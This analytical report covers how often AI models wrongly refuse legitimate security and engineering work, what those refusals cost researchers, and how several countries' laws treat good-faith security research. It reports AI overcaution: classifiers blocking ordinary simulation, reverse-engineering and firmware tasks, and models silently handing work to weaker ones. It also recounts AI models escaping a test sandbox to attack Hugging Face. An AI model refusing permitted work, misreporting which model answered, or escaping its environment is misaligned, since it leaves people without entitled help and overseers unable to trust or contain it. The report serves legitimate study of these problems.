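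Fifteen questions are too few to show that blocks on this kind of question are rare. If a classifier blocks a share p of requests at random, the chance that it blocks none of n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 15 requests, that chance is still about 5% when p is 18%, so 0 blocks out of 15 is compatible with a fairly high block rate.

Other testers reported far more refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a high refusal rate, especially on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a round-up in the AI newsletter The Batch, put that rate at nearly 100%. It also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, and fell back in 100% of ProgramBench tasks.

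The ProgramBench result is the most relevant to systems engineers. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes a test that gives an AI agent a compiled program and its documentation, then asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. The original programs are well-known open-source projects, such as the database SQLite. Their source code is already public, so blocking this work seems to protect very little.

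The type of task explains much of the disagreement. Fixing a known flaw and answering an exam question both look harmless, while studying a compiled program resembles the start of an attack. These June results predate the stricter classifier that Anthropic added when it brought Fable 5 back in July.

#### Large differences within one model

Two later evaluations show how much Fable 5.1's refusal rate depends on the work. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can simulate an environment in text and predict how it will behave. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers a range of tests, including command-line work and reverse engineering, and counts how often a weaker Opus model had to help.

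| Task | Source | Refusals or fallbacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating games | *GlobeBench* | 11 of 334 | 3.3% |
| Command-line work | Vals AI | 23 of 267 | 8.6% |
| Simulating code | *GlobeBench* | 374 of 526 | 71.1% |
| Reverse engineering | Vals AI | 195 of 262 | 74.4% |

Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of all items in *GlobeBench*, but this overall rate is not representative of either the games or the code. Nearly all the refusals cited "violative cyber content", although the benchmark tests simulation, not security.

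*GlobeBench* also independently supports Anthropic's claim that its newer safeguards block less. Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the same items and Opus 5 refused 64.0%, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. Neither source in the table tested Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic reported another large drop in cybersecurity blocks.

Some refusals have no obvious connection to security. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of whether a model hides a statistical marker in its output, found that Fable 5.1 refused some harmless prompts made of number sequences and labelled them "cyber". It found no such refusals from Claude Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5, or in four re-checks in November.

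The measured refusal rate can also depend on how testers count refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026) recorded safeguard messages in only 7 of 801 Fable 5 trials (0.9%) on general command-line tasks, and in 1 of 801 Opus 5 trials. The Fable 5 rate is about a tenth of the rate Vals AI found for Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are more precise. The tasks or settings may have differed, but a count of visible messages can also miss fallbacks to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry and left no sign of it in the answer.

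### Firmware, drivers and the missing test

Spence and colleagues come closest to testing low-level work. They spent more than 5,000 expert hours writing 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen the code in training, and compiled them in different ways into 262 test files. The programs include firmware, games, malware, network protocols and file formats. An agent receives only a compiled file and some supporting material, and has to work out how the program behaves. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

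With its public safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra produced gradable results for only 181 of the 262 files. The researchers attributed the shortfall to frequent cybersecurity refusals, although the tasks were not about exploiting flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol produced gradable results for 254 files, and GPT-5.5 for all 262.

GPT-6 Astra had no graded results for any of the 64 game files or six firmware files, which account for 70 of its 81 missing results. But at least 53 of the 64 malware files were graded. The malware tasks were clearly defensive, since the agent had to undo an infection and keep the user's data intact. In the game tasks, it had to trigger hidden features, which may have looked like cracking a protected program.

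The firmware refusals are easier to justify. Those tasks required the agent to take increasing control of a locked-down chip, which an attacker might also want to do. These refusals are weak evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra would help an engineer write firmware for a new device.

The same test also shows how fallbacks to another model can go unnoticed in a score. Spence and colleagues reported gradable results from Fable 5.1 on 223 files, whereas Vals AI reported that a weaker model, Opus, had assisted on 195 of the 262. Both sets of figures imply that Fable 5.1 fully solved 60 files, so they may describe the same runs. If they do, many of the results credited to Fable 5.1 in the paper include work by Opus. When Vals AI counts every task with a fallback as a failure, its total of solved files drops from 60 to 28.

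As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public test of how often models refuse to help write drivers, firmware, boot code or compilers. Six firmware files from three programs would be too few to estimate that rate even if the tasks were more typical. By the formula above, a model that refused none of the six could still have a true refusal rate of up to 39%. Showing that the rate in one field is probably below 1% would take about 300 independent requests in that field with no refusals.

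#### What a fair test would need

A test of how often models refuse legitimate work should use requests from real projects, such as getting a network card to work with a new operating system or finding out why a board won't start. Engineers in each field would have to confirm that the work is ordinary, because a general security expert might find it strange. The test should also include long sessions with the code, logs and manuals that such projects accumulate.

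Each legitimate task should have a harmful counterpart, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), for example, pairs routine biology tasks with tasks that imitate misuse. In a firmware test, one request might be about an updater that installs only versions approved by the device's owner, while its counterpart is about an updater that hides from the owner. The difference has to be visible in the request or the code; otherwise, the test would measure only the company's policy on unverified users.

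Tests also need to count each outcome separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider and measures both against the same number of attempts. Yang and colleagues also count partial answers separately. Researchers who test refusals in systems engineering should count fallbacks too, publish all of these counts by field with the number of requests in each, and repeat the test when a company updates its classifiers.

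Keeping such a test private would be difficult. Spence and colleagues withhold their programs so that developers can't train models on them, but a tester has to send the tasks to a company's servers to run them. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because the foundation would not let Anthropic keep its private questions.

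## What do wrong refusals cost researchers?

No refusal rate will include the ARC Prize Foundation's verified evaluation of Fable 5, because the foundation never sent the questions. Refusals, and the rules that come with them, can also cost researchers time, the better model, an account or their privacy, and some researchers take their work elsewhere. As of December 2026, the public evidence for these costs varies a lot in quality:

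| Cost | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Lost time | Individual accounts only |
| A weaker model in mid-task | Benchmark scores with and without safeguards |
| Flagged or suspended accounts | Individual accounts, plus totals that cover bans of every kind |
| Surrendered privacy | The companies' own published conditions |
| Work moved to another model | Several named cases, but no count |
| Research not attempted | A few cases, and no estimate |

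### Hugging Face's incident response

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a log of more than 17,000 events (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 16 July 2026). The company's team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

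Hugging Face's team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face wrote that using AI for the analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days.

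Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused at first. Forlini (2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and reported that they had "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

According to SANS, a security training organisation, the human responders rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies because even they could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits.

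It is unclear how much the refusals slowed the response. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, wrote that switching to GLM 5.2 caused a delay, but Hugging Face mentioned none in its disclosure. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days was between AI analysis and the usual methods, so it doesn't show whether a Claude model that answered would have been faster than GLM 5.2. Some delay seems likely because the team had to try one set of models and then switch to another, but it may have been short because Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day.

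The move also had the advantage of keeping all attacker data, including the credentials in it, within Hugging Face's systems. The company advised other defenders to vet a model they can run themselves before they need one. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, gave similar advice: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is surely right about emergencies, since the attack lasted about four days and an application for looser safeguards can take as long.

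### Lost time and weaker answers

The technology press had covered security researchers' complaints well before the attack. In July, TechCrunch reported that limits meant for malicious hackers were hindering both network defenders and researchers who study attacks, according to OODA Loop's brief on the article, *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

In April 2026, Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error every time, according to posts on X reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), a small technology news site. The old sessions stayed blocked, so researchers had to start over.

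Anthropic's July list included exploit development among the activities its classifiers should block, so by that later standard the refusals Becker received were intended. But the same tasks had worked only days earlier. Even if the rule is right, advance notice would have let people finish or save their work.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a much milder request that was blocked that month. Graham Helton had asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. He applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval for dual-use work a few days later. That wait is an annoyance when the question is idle curiosity, but someone with a deadline could have to do the job without the model.

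OpenAI warns on a help page that some cybersecurity requests need additional safety checks, which can take extra time. It says users can instead retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The delay might be trivial for a single question, but it could add up to a long wait for an agent that makes hundreds of requests in a row.

A user who doesn't notice a switch to a weaker model may trust its answers too much. In a February 2026 forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a Codex user wrote that the agent had become slower in the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. One forum post isn't enough to establish why OpenAI made the switch, but the user had paid for the newer model and had to investigate to learn which one was running.

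Other people choose a weaker model themselves. Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Krell's loss doesn't show up in Fable's block rate because he doesn't send Fable the requests it would block. If many security researchers do the same, the rate will fall even if the classifier hasn't improved. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests in its own early testing, so this effect may not explain that drop. But it would distort any figure based on ordinary traffic.

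This is the only effect that has been measured directly. The two measurements are the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and the drop in Fable 5.1's reverse-engineering total when Vals AI counts fallbacks as failures. Both used fixed tasks, and nobody appears to have measured how much longer a researcher's real project takes.

### Lost accounts and surrendered privacy

Losing an account is worse than a refusal because it also ends the help that nobody objected to. In the undated post *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, chasepd described waking up to find that Anthropic had closed their personal account after about a year of regular use. They work in security and had used Claude for code review and threat modelling, and sometimes for bug bounties and practice machines built to be hacked.

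Anthropic refunded the subscription but not chasepd's prepaid API credit. After almost two months, the appeal had produced only an automated message about terms-of-service violations. Only chasepd's side is public, and chasepd is inferring that security work caused the ban. The loss of the account and the long wait are easier to accept, because chasepd experienced them directly.

Published totals don't show how common such cases are. Anthropic reported about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 overturned bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures cover bans for every reason. The low share could mean that wrongful bans are rare, that reviewers seldom reverse decisions, or that they have a long backlog.

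Under OpenAI's rules, a suspension can spread to other people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the models it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity. It tells customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends to contact support.

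If an organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, one analyst's work on a malware sample could cause the whole organisation to lose access, including colleagues who were using the same models for something else. A large company probably has someone whose job includes setting up such identifiers, but a four-person start-up may not learn about them until it has lost access.

Researchers may have to give up some privacy to get permission. techtipsy objected to giving up an exemption from data retention partly because doing so would leave the company's intellectual property less protected. OpenAI's approval for cyber work doesn't automatically include zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store a customer's requests.

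Security researchers have more reason than most people to care about whether AI companies store their conversations, which may contain a client's passwords or a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed yet. A leak would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. None of these accounts includes such a leak, so researchers are accepting a risk, but no loss has been documented. AI companies do need some record of requests to notice an attack that unfolds over several days.

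### Work that moves or never starts

Switching to another model can be cheap. techtipsy finished the blocked repair with a hosted open-weight model, and chasepd found that tasks that had used more than $10 worth of Claude cost about ten cents with models such as MiniMax and Kimi, with very close results. This is one customer's rough estimate, but it suggests that a refusal sometimes leads people to a cheaper model that works about as well.

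According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), security vendors have begun designing products that can use several models, so that one provider's refusal doesn't stop an investigation. Fifteen of them founded an alliance in July and proposed a common design. In a lab exercise at ExtraHop, a threat-detection company, many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw.

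Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A vendor might therefore have wanted several models even if none ever refused, so not all of the expense of using them should be counted as a cost of safeguards.

Abandoned research is the hardest cost to document, because people rarely announce a project they didn't start. The ARC Prize Foundation's decision, which was based on data retention rather than a refusal, is public because people were expecting its results. Refusals did leave a gap in Spence and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra, so readers of their paper know less about the model than the team set out to learn.

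A third possible example comes from techtipsy, an engineer who wanted to know whether published attack code could work against their own services. Claude refused to help, and techtipsy doesn't mention finding out some other way. If many engineers skip such checks, some flaws will stay unfixed longer. That could be the largest harm from wrong refusals, but there are no figures to estimate it with.

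### Why companies accept these costs

When it introduced looser limits for trusted users, OpenAI conceded that its restrictions "have historically created friction for good-faith work". Fortune (2026) reported that the company still deployed its most comprehensive cyber safeguards so far with GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, without "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack.

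The attack on Hugging Face provided stronger evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that its customers face. The models broke out of an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and zero-day flaws (those still unknown to the software's makers) to take test answers from Hugging Face's database.

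The incident that Cisco Talos uses to argue against strict safeguards is also good evidence for having them. Safeguards hindered Hugging Face's responders, but OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack.

People have used public models for real attacks too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which had a copy of the hacker's working files, found that he often gave only vague, unskilled instructions and that Claude supplied the missing details, including the exploit code.

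The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in general terms why such people are dangerous. Doctors know how to poison someone and bridge engineers know how to blow up a bridge, but few do, because the long training that gives them those skills also instils a moral code. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argued that AI gives people the ability without the training, and that those people often belong to no professional community whose rules might restrain them.

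Safeguards don't have to stop everyone to be worthwhile. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, accepts that some developers will never install them and that a single bad actor can be enough to cause harm, but he doesn't conclude that security teams should stop caring about safeguards.

The companies' case depends on a miss being much more costly than a wrong refusal, and that can change from one day to the next. Suppose a wrong refusal normally costs an engineer an hour, worth $100, while answering a harmful request does $10,000 of damage on average. By the formula for the blocking threshold, the company should block any request that has more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. Now suppose that the refusal comes during a break-in, and that the lost hour lets the intruder do $20,000 of damage. The threshold rises to about 67%:

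| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a miss | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $100 | $10,000 | About 1% |
| Break-in under way | $20,000 | $10,000 | About 67% |

A single threshold can't suit both situations. But if a classifier became more lenient whenever a user mentioned an emergency, attackers would claim to have one. A company would instead have to know in advance which users respond to break-ins for a living.

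### Do attackers pay nothing?

Cisco Talos calls the friction that safeguards add to legitimate security work a "safety penalty" and claims that "the adversary pays none of this penalty". Cisco sells security products, so it profits when companies worry about their defences. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, made much the same argument in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails".

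People with less to gain have also argued that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. In June, security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, made this argument in an appeal to the US government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). But they were objecting to the government's limits on Anthropic's models, not to the classifiers. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the signatories pointed to Fable's protections against cyberattacks and noted that these were so aggressive that the cyber community had joked about them on launch day.

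Attackers have other options. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) reported results on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model's answers broke the testers' rules 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. Older safeguards on closed models also posed little obstacle. In more than 1,000 sessions, the hacker whom Uren described triggered only nine flags from Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2.

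Refusals hardly hindered that hacker, but he was using models from late 2025. Anthropic's later safeguards flagged almost every attempt Fable 5 made at ExploitBench, so the same work would probably have been much harder with Fable 5.

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model also gives up some ability. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, came out in January 2026, one to two months after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Independent evaluators found it competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concluded that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the hacker could have managed with an open-weight model on his own computer.

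For harder attacks, the difference can be large. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Forlini relayed a report that GLM 5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. If that were also true of writing exploits, an attacker who had to use GLM 5.2 would succeed about a tenth as often as one with an unguarded Mythos 5. This is only a rough indication, because models that perform similarly overall can differ a lot on one task.

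Cisco Talos' own article gives another reason for doubt. In it, Cisco Talos warns defenders that running a private model requires scarce chips, high upfront spending and specialised staff. It also states that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after AI companies banned those groups. They need chips and staff too, unless they steal access to systems that someone else runs.

Some attackers do use public models, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did with Claude in 2025. Becker argued that no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day by asking such a model to write the exploit. That may be true of a valuable secret flaw, which an attacker would not want an AI company to see. The intruder at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI was testing, not a criminal with a downloaded model. The public never had access to that prototype, with or without safeguards.

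When a classifier blocks a certain kind of request, neither attackers nor defenders can use the model for it. Defenders can apply for an exemption, which attackers could get only by lying and risking exposure. But attackers can wait for a better model or try several, while a defender has to work when the attack comes and may have a contract that restricts where client data can go.

The claim that refusals don't hinder attackers is therefore nearly true for routine attacks but wrong for the most difficult ones. How true it is will also change over time, because each new open-weight model reduces how much harm safeguards on closed models can prevent, and each advance by the leading companies increases that amount.

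### Researchers without a large employer

Hugging Face had the machines to run open-weight models and engineers who knew those models. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations could not have switched to one so quickly. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for people who don't own an expensive server, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM 5.2. Many businesses could afford that, but most students could not. Renting an open-weight model, as techtipsy did, costs far less, though the data then leaves the researcher's own machines.

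Being well known may also help. By 21 July, five days after disclosing the break-in, Hugging Face was in OpenAI's trusted access programme. After almost two months, chasepd was still waiting for a person at Anthropic to respond. The two cases involve different companies and requests, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to help a firm that its own models had attacked. Helton's approval after a few days also shows that the process can be fast. Still, chasepd had the impression that Anthropic was more tolerant of security work on a company's enterprise account than on a personal one.

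None of the companies publishes figures on refusals or bans by users' experience or the size of their employer, so the evidence that independent researchers suffer most is limited to a few cases and some plausible reasoning. A consultant who works alone has no colleague with another account, no legal department to read the terms of an exemption, and no pay for time spent on an appeal.

Newcomers have a further problem because they resemble the people Schneier worries about. They want abilities they haven't yet acquired through training, and many don't belong to a professional community. Someone practising on a machine built to be hacked may type instructions as vague as those of the hacker in Uren's account. A company that trusts only established professionals would turn away some dangerous amateurs, but also many people trying to become professionals.

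An experienced analyst who gets a refusal can usually do the work by hand and knows it is legitimate. A student may have no other way to do it and may not know enough to recognise the refusal as a mistake.

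## How does computer-crime law recognise good-faith research?

A student who can't get a model's help may decide to practise on someone else's system, which is a crime in most countries. People who mean well run into the same laws. Suppose a patient suspects that a clinic's website is showing medical records to strangers. To confirm this before reporting it, the patient has to open someone else's record, which is also how a thief would begin.

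Lawmakers, prosecutors and judges have had to decide how to treat the patient differently from the thief. Their solutions differ in what the patient would have to show and how safely the patient could rely on them.

### The American law on unauthorised access

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* explains that the Act makes it illegal to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Act contains no exception for research. It also allows people and companies to sue over certain losses, so the clinic might take the patient to court even if no prosecutor brought charges.

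How the law treats good-faith research depends largely on what counts as authorisation. If a website's terms of use forbid security testing, a customer who logs in normally and runs a test has permission to use the site but not to test it. For years, American courts disagreed about whether this was a crime.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a law-enforcement database for an improper purpose, since his job gave him access to it. Mann noted in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the ruling firmly rejected the broad interpretation the Justice Department had pressed in recent years.

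Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). A person either can enter a particular part of a system or can't, and their reason for entering doesn't matter. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the Court worried that treating every breach of a computer-use policy as a crime would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people.

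After *Van Buren*, a researcher with an ordinary account who tests only the parts of a service open to that account is much safer from prosecution, even if the terms of use forbid testing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had objected that the lower court's approach let private companies turn their terms of use into criminal law.

The ruling helps the patient less, because the patient had no right to see the other record. Akin Gump notes that the Court also did not settle how a wrongdoer must get past a gate. If the clinic had no technical barrier, the patient could argue that the gate was open and the clinic could reply that its written rules had closed it, but nobody could know in advance which argument would win.

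### The Justice Department's definition of good faith

In May 2022, the department changed its instructions to federal prosecutors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, they should no longer charge anyone under the Act for good-faith security research. The department's definition has three elements, all of which the patient would have to meet:

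| Element of the definition | What it would mean for the patient |
|---|---|
| The person accesses a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw | Looking up a neighbour's diagnosis would not qualify, even if it also exposed the flaw |
| The person works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | Open as few records as possible and change nothing |
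| The person uses the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device, machine or online service, or of the people who use it | Use the discovery to get the website repaired, or to warn others who run similar ones |

The wording requires that access be "solely" for good-faith work on a flaw, but the results need only be used "primarily" for security, so a researcher may also use them to build a career. The second element concerns how the researcher designed the work, so a careful engineer whose test unexpectedly crashes a device could still qualify. This matters in low-level engineering, where even a well-planned test can leave a circuit board unusable.

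The definition doesn't require researchers to report their findings to the system's owner, and it doesn't rule out payment, such as bug bounties. But someone who finds flaws in devices in order to extort their owners is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research (Legal News, 2022).

Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act. If the specialists advise against a charge, the prosecutors must tell the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get the Deputy's approval. This gives researchers some protection against a single overzealous prosecutor who doesn't understand their work.

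A charging policy is much weaker than a law. A defendant can't win an acquittal by showing that the prosecutor ignored it, and a later administration can withdraw it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warned that it also has no effect on civil claims. The clinic could therefore still sue the patient. The article also questioned how much the policy changed what prosecutors were already doing.

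A year earlier, in *Van Buren*, the government argued that its charging policy already limited whom it would prosecute, but the Supreme Court did not accept that as a reason to read the Act broadly.

### The copyright rules for locked devices

Another American law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, makes it unlawful to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright protects software, including firmware, so an engineer who bypasses the lock on their own router to look for flaws in its firmware could be liable.

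The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions from its ban on circumvention every three years. Each exemption covers a particular kind of work and lasts until the next round, as IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* (2024) explains. The Librarian first granted a broad exemption for security research in 2015, covering consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. The 2018 round removed the list of device types. The 2021 round dropped a condition that the research must not break any other law, although researchers remain liable under those laws.

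To use the copyright exemption, a researcher needs either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research closely follows the one in the exemption, but the exemption also prohibits using or keeping the results in a way that makes copyright infringement easier.

In October 2024, the Librarian renewed the existing exemptions that someone had petitioned to renew, including this one. Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* counted 37 renewal petitions and 11 for new or wider exemptions. The current exemptions run until October 2027, so the Copyright Office has to complete another round before then. Until it does, an engineer planning a four-year study of locked firmware can't be certain the last part will be lawful.

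#### The failed request to cover AI research

In one of the new petitions in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to bypass protective measures on generative AI platforms so that researchers could look for biases and other faults, according to OlarteMoure's *AI security research under DMCA*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported an exemption for AI modelled on the one for security research.

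The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) treated the exemption request as a class called "Generative AI Research". Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, recommended against it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems is important but found that researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than copyright law. Another official, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

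Two months after the refusal, Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* that the office regarded common techniques for testing AI models as lawful under section 1201. The refusal therefore mattered less than it might have, because researchers who use those techniques didn't need the exemption.

Perlmutter's reasoning also shows that no exemption can oblige an AI company to keep a researcher's account open or answer a question. An exemption only removes a legal penalty, so a classifier could still refuse the same engineers even if Congress added the research exemption to every hacking law.

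In 2024, the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their models, and not to suspend the accounts of people who do it. Without the second promise, researchers who test a model's safeguards can lose access to it, because their prompts look like those of someone trying to misuse it.

Such a safe harbour would protect people who study AI models. It wouldn't necessarily cover an engineer who uses a model to study something else, such as a router. That engineer can already legally examine the firmware and mainly wants the model's help doing it.

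### Belgium and Portugal

Some European countries protect researchers in their criminal law. Since 15 February 2023, Belgium has protected ethical hackers from criminal liability under certain conditions, even without the consent of the organisation they test, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). The Belgian parliament later included the rules in a cybersecurity law of April 2024.

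The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities* gives the main conditions. A researcher must not intend to defraud anyone or cause harm, and may do only what is needed to show that a flaw exists. They must report the flaw as soon as possible to the system's owner and to the Centre, a government agency. They may not demand payment unless the owner agreed beforehand, as in a bug bounty or a commissioned penetration test. The law also restricts publication of the flaw.

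A short article by DNS Belgium, which manages web addresses ending in .be, explains that researchers may show that they could have collected or destroyed data, but they lose the law's protection if they actually collect or destroy it. The patient in the example could therefore get into trouble for downloading a hundred records to make their report more convincing.

Belgium protects good-faith researchers who meet certain conditions, but the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium cautions that other rules may apply if a product or system is wholly or partly outside the country. A Belgian clinic, for example, may store its records in several countries without telling its patients, so someone who meets every condition may still not know whether another country's law also applies.

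Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025, and it came into force on 3 April 2026 (ECIJA, *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal*, 2026). It adds an article called "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity" to the country's cybercrime law (translation from Cybersecurity Help, *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*). The article covers illegal access to a system and the interception of data.

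To qualify for protection in Portugal, researchers must act solely to find flaws they did not create, and must help improve security by disclosing them properly. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay or do more than the work requires. Within ten days of the flaw being fixed, they must delete any data they obtained, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

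Portuguese law also excludes certain methods altogether, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing and installing malware, even when the person using them has good intentions. A list like this is easier for researchers to follow than a general duty to be proportionate, but it can rule out careful tests that would harm nobody.

In *A Safer Future for Security Research*, HackerOne welcomed the Portuguese change and argued that legal uncertainty discourages research and slows reporting. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, so it benefits when more people feel safe taking part.

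Germany has moved more slowly. Its justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 to protect researchers who report flaws in good faith. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) were still calling for changes to the law in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, an August 2026 white paper from the country's main association of computer scientists that includes a chapter on people who find security holes.

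### The proposed British defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share flaws, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. CyberUp is an industry group that has campaigned for such a defence since 2020.

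Until then, the campaign had made little progress in Parliament. Members of both houses had proposed a defence in amendments to several bills, but had withdrawn them or failed to get them adopted. In February 2026, a House of Commons committee debated a clause that would have required the government to review within a year whether a defence would improve security (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*). Members withdrew that proposal too, after assurances from ministers.

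In May 2026, the government announced that it would rewrite the Act, as The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported. The government did not publish the details. A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described them, citing several unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They said the defence would cover only researchers who scan internet-connected systems, and that these researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw.

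Belgium's rule lets researchers do whatever is necessary to show that a flaw exists. System owners often want this proof before they act on a report. A researcher who had to stop after finding a possible flaw couldn't confirm it or judge how serious it was, so the owner might ignore the warning.

Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. Officials reportedly said about 300 people held the accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that a rule tied to job titles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Such a rule would also not protect hobbyists or a patient who finds a flaw by accident.

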